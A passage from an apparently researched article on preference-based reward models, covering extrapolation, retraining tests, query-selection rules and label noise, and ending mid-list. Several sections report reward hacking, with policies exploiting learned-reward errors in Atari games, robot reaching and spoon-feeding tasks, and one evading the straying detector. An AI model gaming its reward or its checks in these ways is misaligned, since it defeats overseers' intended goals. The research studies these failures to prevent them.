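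More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the Bradley–Terry assumption held.

### What neural networks do beyond their data

Real reward models can fit a reward function whose slope changes, unlike the model in the length example. But letting that model change slope at x = 1 would not be enough, because queries between 0.6 and 1 provide no information about the slope above 1. The model would then be correctly specified, but the queries still would not determine the correct slope there.

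Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, they divide the mean squared difference between the functions' predicted gaps on the compared pairs by the mean squared difference between the functions across the test outputs. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions, and the bound on the model's error is proportional to 1 divided by connectivity. In the length example with a bend, connectivity is zero for any test that includes longer answers, so there is no guarantee.

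In their 16-item simulation, they varied how strongly the comparisons favoured high-scoring or low-scoring responses. Strong concentration at either end lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy over the full set of items, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The trained network had the same architecture as the one that generated the true scores, so misspecification does not explain the poor accuracy.

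The architecture and training procedure determine any score that the comparisons leave undetermined. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Almost immediately outside the training range, the networks' predictions became linear along directions from the origin. Linear regressions on those predictions had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

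These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered enough directions, but not if some inputs were always positive or one input never changed. A ReLU network trained on the queries in the length example might well continue the line, so the example is plausible. The formal proof applies only to very wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss, but the experiments also included deeper networks.

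Other evidence is more reassuring. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. If the learned score at x = 3 fell to 0.8, the average in the queried region, the model would give that answer a 45% chance of beating x = 1. That is still far from 12%, but a policy would no longer gain by writing such long answers.

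*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that the proof for ReLU does not necessarily extend to the smoother units in current networks. A network built from one of these units, GELU, diverged on both sides when measured, even though GELU itself flattens out on one side. Given these mixed results, it would be unwise to assume that a particular reward model will give unfamiliar outputs either extreme or average scores.

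### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

Employers rarely hire people they would normally reject, though the Air Forces did so in their experiment. A developer can have a judge evaluate any output, however bad, with one comparison. The data is therefore missing largely by choice, and there is less need for a formula to estimate what it would contain. But while an employer has a list of its applicants, a developer can't list everything a policy might produce, and so still has to choose which kinds of output to have judged.

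Applicants also mostly don't search for a test's mistakes. Some prepare or exaggerate, but each has only a few attempts, whereas training a policy involves a huge number. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 outputs correctly, except that it gives the worst one the highest score. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%, but choosing the highest-scoring output still gives the worst one.

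The policy outputs that a reward model scores also change during training, and the reward model causes much of the change. Applicants change too, as Steel and Fariborzi found, but over decades and mostly for reasons unrelated to any one test. Munos and colleagues argue that the shift in a policy's outputs requires relearning the reward model completely in each round.

Finally, a reward model has far more parameters than a hiring formula, which may combine only a handful of test scores. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the final representation of a response alone has 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) discuss the idea that a shift in inputs is harmless if the model is complex enough, but they answer that too much complexity makes the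 estimates vary enormously from one sample to another, so in practice some compromise is necessary.

Pretraining changes that trade-off, because a reward model usually starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Its features can therefore link an unjudged output to similar outputs that judges have compared. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another reward model as the judge.

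| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 8.96 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 15.14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.85 |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 3.30 |

The last two datasets emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Training on them lowered accuracy by seven or eight percentage points but still left it far above chance. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to larger gaps between the learned scores. The result is encouraging for pretrained features, but the experiment did not vary the quality of the compared responses, so it cannot show how well a reward model trained on comparisons between strong responses would score weak ones.

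## Do reward models trained mostly on good behaviour fail in simulated control tasks?

Simulated control tasks come with a true reward, so researchers can train a policy on a learned reward and then measure the policy's performance against the true one. In the most direct experiment on this question, the more the comparisons were concentrated on good behaviour, the worse the learned reward was for training new policies. The policy that had trained alongside the reward model still did well. The experiment does not establish the cause, and equally bad failures have occurred when the comparisons covered a wide range of behaviour.

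In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing a learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and judging that policy by the true reward. Most earlier work had judged only the original policy, which can do well even if the reward model is wrong about behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Failing the retraining test may not matter to a developer who needs only the original policy and can discard the reward model, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger learning algorithm.

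### The HalfCheetah experiment

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses some for effort. McKinney and colleagues picked 50-step clips at random, so no acquisition rule favoured good behaviour. A simulated judge compared the clips using the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Each run had 50 rounds of about 40 comparisons, 2,000 in total. They varied only how long the policy trained between rounds, with total training ranging from 1 to 8 million steps.

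A policy that trains for longer between rounds improves more before the judge sees it again. In the first 160,000 steps after the opening round, a run with the smallest budget went through eight more rounds and collected roughly 300 comparisons of early, clumsy running. A run with the largest budget went through one more round and collected roughly 40. In the example datasets that McKinney and colleagues plotted, clips from an 8-million-step run clustered at high true reward, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the reward range much better.

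Each budget had ten runs of reward learning, and five new policies were retrained on each resulting reward, for a total of 50 retrained policies per budget. Larger budgets gave better original policies but worse retrained ones.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the high-reward region and gives poor guidance to a policy that is still bad at running. The original policy learned to run under earlier versions of the reward model, which were fitted to its own early attempts, so it did not need that guidance from the final version. A retrained policy starts out flailing under the final version, whose training data includes little flailing. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

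The experiment also did not isolate the effect of concentration. Longer training gave the policy more time to exploit the errors of each interim reward model. A policy that runs well also probably repeats much the same gait, so its clips would be similar in movement as well as in quality. Misspecification is an unlikely explanation, because the true reward is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs, which a neural network can easily represent.

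Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, came closer to changing only the comparisons. They collected all the comparisons before training any policy, and in one condition the simulated judge skipped every pair in which both attempts fell below a threshold of true reward. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a judge that answered every query, but the resulting policy was far worse. The data still included comparisons of bad attempts with good ones, but none between two bad attempts, which a policy that still performs badly would need to improve. The result fits McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis well, although skipping pairs also leaves fewer comparisons, which may account for some of the damage.

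A retrained policy can do badly because it finds bad behaviour that the reward model overrates, or because it gets too little guidance to learn anything. The true returns that McKinney and colleagues compared cannot separate the two. Tien and colleagues also tried HalfCheetah, with attempts that ranged from expert to random, and they reported learned scores as well:

| Comparisons | Learned score of the trained policy | Learned score of an expert policy | Trained policy's true reward, as a share of the expert's |
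|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 47% |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 86% |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 36% |

The reward model overrated a mediocre policy when trained on 780 comparisons. After training on 52,326, it correctly scored the expert far higher, but the policy trained with it still did badly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning and expect more careful tuning to fix it. If they are right, a reward model can learn HalfCheetah's reward reasonably well from varied data. But even their middle dataset was more than three times the size of McKinney and colleagues', so the amount of data may explain part of this result.

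McKinney and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns reward for reaching one corner. More training between rounds caused no significant drop in the retrained policies' performance. The learned reward did get worse after 400,000 steps as measured by EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best. McKinney and colleagues think the grid may be too simple for a gradual decline, since the policy either finds the best route in every round or explores too little to learn anything. Performance may also have held up because they calculated the retrained policy directly from the learned reward, without trial and error, so poor guidance for untrained policies could not have hurt it.

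### Two rooms and five networks

The second grid shows more clearly what goes wrong. It has 20 by 20 cells, and a wall with a gap two cells wide divides it into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons often included too little of the outside room to determine its rewards.

Some policies retrained with a single reward network did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had mistakenly given some outside cells high scores, which could lead a retrained policy to leave the inside room.

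The design of the network made such errors likely. Each cell had its own separate input, so the network had no information about which cells were neighbours and could learn very little about outside cells from comparisons of inside ones. This is close to the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, in which each response's reward is independent of the others. A network that received the cells' coordinates might have made fewer errors of this kind, or at least different ones.

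McKinney and colleagues then tried an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. They put the outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. Every retrained policy now did at least as well as its original. The original policies had hardly changed, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 200 unvisited cells have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate is typically about 2.7. Averaging five networks with independent errors of this size reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45 and the typical largest overestimate to about 1.2. That may be low enough for the inside room to score highest.

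Averaging networks does not remove an error they all share. In the earlier example of answer length, five straight lines fitted to answers below the ideal length would all keep rising beyond it. McKinney and colleagues used only one network in HalfCheetah, so the ensemble's success in the two rooms does not show that an ensemble would have prevented the retrained runners from failing. They warn that remedies that work in small experiments may not work in larger ones.

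### Failures from other kinds of data

Researchers had seen learned rewards fail years before this, often with data that was not mainly good behaviour. The endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw came from queries collected near the start of training, when a policy mostly behaves badly. The reward model then had to score much better play than it had been trained on.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran an early version of the retraining test on nine games. They trained reward models alongside policies with 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from a simulated judge. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. Although picking the best run should have favoured the frozen rewards, the new agents did not do significantly better than the originals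 in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the learned reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, so the agents were exploiting errors in the reward model, not merely lacking guidance.

Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model for Montezuma's Revenge on simulated preferences. It agreed well with the game's score on the finished policy's own play, but retraining a policy on the frozen reward still failed. The reward model's training data was not mostly good play, because they collected comparisons throughout training, and more of them early than late. Their result shows that a reward can work for one policy and fail for the next, but it doesn't show that concentration on good behaviour is the reason.

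Persistent exploitation appeared only when the reward model was frozen. During normal training, the judge can give a loophole a lower rating as soon as the policy starts using it.

Tien and colleagues' main experiments show that a wide range of quality isn't enough either. They made an expert policy act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, then formed 52,326 pairs from the resulting attempts. The three main tasks were moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

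| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts had approached the mouth from in front of the face. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. This is almost exactly the length example with x = 3. The attempts varied widely in quality but hardly at all in direction, and the reward model needed variation in both.

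The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. High speeds were correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the policy reached speeds far beyond any in that data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities, the policy improved greatly. This did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was relevant. Penalising policies for straying from the training data did not help either. The policy seems to have also exploited errors in the separate network used to detect straying.

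Adding new comparisons also failed to fix the policy, which is harder to reconcile with the Atari results. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten new attempts from the latest policy, had the simulated judge compare them with each other and with the old attempts, and updated both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy remained bad. Tien and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration. It updated a reward model and a policy that had already gone wrong instead of retraining them from scratch, which may be harder than catching each loophole as it appears. The result is still a good reason to doubt that online feedback always solves the problem.

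*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low expected test error in the reward model guarantees a policy close to the best available. But an error that looks low may not be low enough, mainly because the policy's behaviour shifts during training.

### Retraining tests and related results since 2024

Later retraining tests have had milder results, though none described here repeats the comparison of budgets in HalfCheetah. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained part of the reward model to predict what would happen next, using everything the policy had done, not just the clips the judge compared. They then froze the rewards and used them to train new policies. On a simulated walking robot, these did slightly worse than the originals, and the researchers suggest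 overfitting as the cause. On a four-legged robot, they sometimes did better. The reward models were ensembles of three networks, which may have helped.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ran the test as a follow-up to McKinney and colleagues. They started with flawed hand-written rewards and corrected them using preferences between the current policy's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. With much longer training, the policy for the pandemic task improved further, but the one for glucose monitoring got worse. A reward can therefore pass a retraining test of one length and fail a longer one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the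 same number of steps as during reward learning, which is sensible but limits how the reward can be used.

A reward model can also become less accurate in a region it once scored correctly. *FLoRA* (2025) reports this in a simulated drawer-closing task, after ordinary fine-tuning adapted a robot reward model to new preferences. Such forgetting is less likely to explain the HalfCheetah result, because McKinney and colleagues kept the old comparisons in the training data.

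The best recent evidence for including bad behaviour comes from *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots. One version trained on 1,709 demonstrations with no failures, and another trained on the same demonstrations plus 1,929 failed attempts from a simulator. The failures produced the largest gains on every measure of how well the model ranked attempts. Adding them also more than doubled the amount of data, which may explain some of the improvement.

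## Does concentrating queries on strong responses harm reward models for language models?

In an experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, training reward models mainly on pairs of strong responses produced about four fifths of the improvement that training on random pairs did. Two strong responses are usually close in quality, which makes their labels less reliable. The results do not show whether the smaller improvement came from these less reliable labels, the lack of weak responses, or both.

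The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response. An acquisition rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the researchers used the new labels to update an ensemble of 20 small networks that guided the rule's later choices. They then trained a fresh reward model on the whole dataset and scored it on RewardBench 2, which covers factuality, mathematics, safety and three other categories. The language model they started from scored 0.290.

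### How the rules choose a pair

The ensemble gives each response an estimated reward and a range around it, which is wide where the 20 networks disagree. Suppose the ranges for four responses are 2 to 3 for A, 1 to 3.5 for B, −2 to −1 for C, and −3 to 1 for D. A and B look strong, and C and D look weak. Five of the rules use these ranges:

- **Double Thompson sampling** takes the highest response in each of two random draws from the ranges. It would pick A and B, because neither C nor D can beat A.
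- **MaxMinLCB** first picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, which is A. It then picks the rival that A is least certain to beat, which is B.
- **Double reversed Thompson sampling** (DRTS) pairs the highest response in one draw with the lowest in another, so it would compare A or B with C or D.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow. That is B, which could be as high as 3.5, and D, which could be as low as −3.
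- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the most uncertain preference probability, whatever the quality. It would choose C and D, since C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 5% to 88%.

The other four rules don't use the ensemble. Random choice pairs any two responses. The UltraFeedback rule, named after an earlier dataset, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst, which takes a lot of computation. DeltaQwen always pairs responses from the same two models, Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, and labels the larger model's response as better without using the judge.

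| Rule | Mean rating of preferred response | Mean rating of the other response | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.230 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.318 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.339 |
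| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues do not count differences below 0.02 as significant. The two rules that seek the best responses, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, scored about 0.05 below random choice. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which pair strong responses with weak ones, scored 0.034 and 0.061 above random choice.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three more sets of prompts:

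| Prompts | Random | Double Thompson sampling | MaxMinLCB | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (60,000) | +0.278 | +0.224 | +0.230 | +0.312 | +0.339 |
| Skywork (80,000) | +0.223 | +0.219 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.262 |
| Both of these combined (140,000) | +0.269 | +0.247 | +0.219 | +0.309 | +0.292 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | +0.360 | +0.243 | +0.264 | +0.348 | +0.383 |

Both top-seeking rules did worse than random choice on every set, though one of the eight deficits was only 0.004. The pattern is fairly convincing, even though the combined set is not independent evidence.

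The advantage of pairing strong responses with weak ones is less secure. When the researchers reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds on the UltraFeedback prompts, the average gains were +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random choice. The higher figures in the tables may partly reflect tuning. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on RewardBench 2, which they also used for the results. Random choice had no settings to tune. This casts doubt on the wins over random choice but makes the losses more believable, because the top-seeking rules were tuned the same way and still lost.

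### A wide gap is not enough

The two responses in each DeltaQwen pair differed by 1.6 points on average, compared with about 1.0 for random pairs, yet DeltaQwen's gain was by far the smallest. It also came last on the other three prompt sets, with gains between +0.085 and +0.153. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of diversity, since every comparison involves the same two models from one family.

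A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise the larger model's writing. That would help little in ranking responses by other models, or two responses by the same model. The comparisons leave out differences that matter, as they do when all the training responses are in English. Some of DeltaQwen's labels must also be wrong, because the smaller model will sometimes give the better answer.

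The same data worked well for training policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DeltaQwen produced the largest average DPO gain of any rule, +0.137 across four benchmarks, though much of it came from a single benchmark. A dataset can therefore be good for training a policy directly but bad for training a reward model.

### Label noise or missing coverage?

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the failure of the top-seeking rules to small gaps in quality, which make the labels ambiguous. But the datasets also contain few weak responses and draw heavily on recent large models. A reward model trained on them could have learned from too many wrong labels, learned too little about weak responses, or both.

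Small reward gaps do make labels less reliable. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge each of 512 response pairs 12 times and sorted the pairs by the gap between the two responses' learned rewards. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, fewer than 40% got the same verdict all 12 times, and nearly 40% split between 6–6 and 9–3. Among the 20% with the largest gaps, more than half got the same verdict every time. GPT-4 also agreed more often with the original human labels when the gap was large.

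Lin and colleagues then trained reward models only on the pairs with the largest gaps. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, but the resulting policies improved. For Llama 2 7B, keeping the top 60% of pairs raised the policy's win rate against the preferred responses in the test set from 80% to 90%, with GPT-4 as the judge. A random subset did not give this improvement. These were the best results from several subset sizes, so they probably overstate the improvement somewhat. Keeping only 40% of the pairs generally worked less well than keeping 50% or 60%, which the researchers attributed to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

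They also report higher "calibrated accuracy", but this figure is calculated from the reward model's own score gaps and can rise just because the scores spread out. Since actual accuracy did not change, the increase is weak evidence of a better reward model.

When Lin and colleagues reversed the filter and kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Because the filter selected by gap rather than quality, a shortage of weak responses is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that unreliable labels can seriously harm reward models by themselves. But the reward model that measured the gaps had trained on the same labels. Pairs whose labels contradicted the general pattern would tend to end up with small gaps, so the filter may have kept an unusual number of misleading pairs.

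The judge in the experiment with 30 models had a different kind of noise. It ran without randomness, so it would give the same pair the same label every time, and querying it again about two excellent responses would repeat any mistake instead of averaging it out. It also calculated fractional ratings, so it almost never produced a tie, however small the difference.

InfoMax provides some evidence that small gaps are not the whole explanation. Its pairs differed by only 0.5 points on average, about half the gap between random pairs, because it kept choosing small, erratic models. If small gaps alone caused the harm, InfoMax should probably have done worse than random choice, but its average gain over the four prompt sets was +0.287, against +0.283 for random choice. However, its gaps were still two to three times as large as those of the top-seeking rules, so the harm could begin only at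 smaller gaps.

More data did not obviously help the top-seeking rules either. Their deficits were largest on the Tulu 3 prompts, the biggest set, at 0.117 and 0.096. This weakly suggests that the deficits come from missing coverage rather than independent labelling errors, which should matter less as data accumulates. But a judge's consistent mistakes would also persist with more data, and the sets differ in their prompts as well as their size.

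The published results give only one overall RewardBench 2 score for each rule, so they don't show whether the top-seeking reward models failed mainly on weak responses or also did worse on strong ones. Poor coverage would be the more likely cause in the first case, and noisy labels in the second.

An experiment could separate the two by controlling the gap and the quality level independently. Researchers could use a gold reward model in place of the judge, as Gao and colleagues did, and build several training sets with the same prompts and the same number of pairs. One set would contain only strong pairs, one only weak pairs, and one pairs from every level, with the same distribution of gaps in all three. The mix of models that wrote the responses should also match as closely as possible. Each set would come in two versions:

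1. The label is a single random draw from the gold model's preference probability, as if one judge had answered once.
2. The label is the probability itself, so it contains no noise at any gap.

The tests would use strong, weak and mixed pairs separately, again with matched gaps so that attenuation doesn't affect the comparison. Noise and coverage could easily both contribute to the deficit from training on strong pairs. If noise is the main problem, exact labels should remove most of that deficit. If coverage is the problem, the reward model should misjudge weak responses even with exact labels.

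### Near-ties and random selection

Research on near-ties seems to support querying the close comparisons that did badly here. Zhao and Jun start with a pool of prompts, each with two responses, and try to predict the winner of every pair. Many existing methods query wherever the estimated reward gap is most uncertain, even if the winner is already clear. For example, a gap between 0.5 and 3.5 is estimated much less precisely than one between −0.3 and 0.5, but only the second leaves the winner in doubt, so a label for that pair is more useful.

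Their first algorithm spreads queries to minimise the largest ratio, across all pairs in the pool, of the estimated gap's standard error to the true gap's size. The true gaps are unknown, so in practice the algorithm has to estimate them as labels arrive. A simpler algorithm repeatedly queries the pair that is most uncertain by a new measure. Zhao and Jun report better accuracy than existing methods on real and synthetic data, as well as gains in best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

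This conflicts less than it seems to with the failure of the top-seeking rules, because two responses can be nearly tied without being near the top. The theory also assumes that the reward model can represent the true preferences exactly, in which case choosing pairs by their features does not bias the fit. And it concerns ordering the pairs in a given pool, not responses unlike any in it.

The mathematics also shows why two strong responses may make a poor query. In a linear reward model, the information in a label depends not only on p(1 − p), which favours ties, but also on how much the two responses' features differ. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap:

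| Reward gap | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 |

The wider pair is more than 40 times as informative, even though its label is easier to predict. With many features, a near-tie is most useful when the responses differ a lot in ways that cancel out, for example when one is clear but has a small error and the other is correct but hard to follow. Two polished answers from similar large models may hardly differ.

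Random selection has also been hard to beat when the policy generates the candidate responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an active rule in online DPO, where the current policy generates new responses throughout training. The rule selected the prompts where the policy's output was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. This gap measures how much more likely training has made one response relative to the other.

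The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a strong reward model as the judge, the active rule and random selection each won roughly 50–60% of comparisons with the starting policy, with no meaningful difference between them. The active rule took about 20 times as long per cycle, but it helped when training was unstable. In harmlessness training for Gemma 2B, random selection reduced accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, while the active rule left it almost unchanged. The size of the drop varied greatly between runs, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of it.

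The active rule selected for wide gaps, so this experiment is closer to a test of pairing strong responses with weak ones and does not test concentrating queries at the top. Its results on such pairing conflict with those of the experiment that used 30 models, where DRTS and DeltaUCB produced average gains of +0.127 and +0.120 with DPO, compared with +0.046 for random choice.

The difference in candidates is a plausible explanation, since one policy's responses to a prompt vary much less in quality than responses from 30 models. A result from Melikidze and colleagues fits this explanation. When they limited DRTS to the 15 largest models, its average gain from DPO fell from +0.112 to +0.017. With the 15 smallest models it was +0.073, and with the five largest and five smallest it was +0.090. DRTS still selected the widest gaps, but a pool of strong models had few wide gaps to select. They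 tested only policies, so this is indirect evidence about reward models.

### When the top is the weak region

Developers can also have too few comparisons between strong responses, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022. When they tested their reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They attributed this partly to the shortage of excellent responses in the training data, but also to attenuation and the difficulty of telling sophisticated responses apart, which are not coverage problems.

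The make-up of their data suggests that coverage contributed. Of about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, 44,000 came from an early model with no preference training. Another 52,000 came from a system that usually generated 16 responses and kept the best. Only 22,000 came from the later, better policies. Collecting more comparisons of strong responses was a sensible remedy, and there is also a theoretical argument that accuracy on these responses matters most to a policy.

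Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested both directions. Their judges were language models fine-tuned to read two answers and name the better one, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. One group of judges trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and another on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Both groups saw the same questions. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, labelled from known solutions, so there was little label noise.

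A judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so coin-flipping would score 25%. On new questions, the averages over three base models and three training methods were:

| Judges trained on | Accuracy on weaker models' answers | Accuracy on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Stronger models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

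Training on stronger models' answers lowered the judges' performance on weaker models' answers by only about one point, with individual results ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. A test on multiple-choice questions from many subjects had a similar pattern, with smaller differences.

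Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on weaker models' answers and continued training them on those of stronger models. They describe the result as a more balanced adaptation, but the judges' raw scores on stronger models' answers were still about four points below those of judges trained only on such answers. New questions lowered scores more than new models did. Judges usually scored between 2 and 10 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on questions from their training data, even though the answers were new in both cases.

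These results are good evidence that a reward model needs new comparisons as policies improve, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need bad responses in its training data. Stronger models still make mistakes, and every training pair contained one right answer and one wrong one, whereas the top-seeking rules usually produced pairs of good responses. A closer test would train judges only on pairs of correct solutions, one better explained than the other, and then measure how well they grade wrong ones.

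## Is accuracy among the best outputs enough for a policy trained on the reward?

Accuracy among the best outputs is enough only if the reward model also scores every bad output below them. Misordering the bad outputs usually does very little harm to a competent policy, which is a strong reason to concentrate queries near the performance frontier. But one rare kind of bad output with a very high score can ruin a policy, and comparisons between good outputs may never reveal it.

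### Learning only what affects behaviour

A policy uses the reward only to choose what to do, and much of the true reward never affects that choice. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for a person. It can take only four steps, and walls block some of its paths, so only two routes could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears can't change which route is better. The robot needs only two queries, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

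Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution and find a good policy for each. Any of these policies could plausibly be the best one.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the distribution.

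In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a simulated expert rated clips of their movement. Regret, the shortfall from the best policy's total reward, was much lower with this method after 20 queries:

| How the rule chose clips | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
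| Most informative about which policy is better | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The policies were better because the learned reward was accurate where it affected the choice of policy, though it was not necessarily more accurate overall. A neural-network version of the method also learned faster on average across eight standard control tasks, although it did worse than random queries on a few, including HalfCheetah. Lindner and colleagues designed the method to find a good policy in a single environment, and caution that it might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises.

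*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour. The designer decides what counts as the same, such as ranking all trajectories alike. The acquisition rule then picks the query that is expected to leave the remaining plausible reward functions in closest agreement by that standard.

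The designer can measure agreement on the outputs that the reward will score, even if the queries come from elsewhere. In one experiment, simulated judges compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and the learned reward was then used on a philosophy forum. Choosing queries by this measure worked better than choosing them to gain as much information as possible about the reward's parameters. However, the true rewards were weighted sums of a few measured features, such as readability, and so were much simpler than human judgement.

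Neither method restricts queries to good outputs. If the reward model is uncertain enough about a bad output that it could be excellent, some plausibly optimal policy will produce it, and the method of Lindner and colleagues can then query it. The method would miss the output if the reward model were confidently wrong, or if none of the candidate policies produced it. The argument for learning only what affects behaviour is therefore sound, but it supports querying any output that could look best, including some that are bad.

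### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make the mathematical case for accuracy at the top. Their theorem concerns the exact optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective, which reweights the starting policy's outputs by the exponential of the learned reward over β. It rests on three assumptions:

- For each prompt, the true rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An output's true reward is then also its win rate, the chance that it beats a random output from the starting policy.
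- The learned reward is a function f of the true reward alone.
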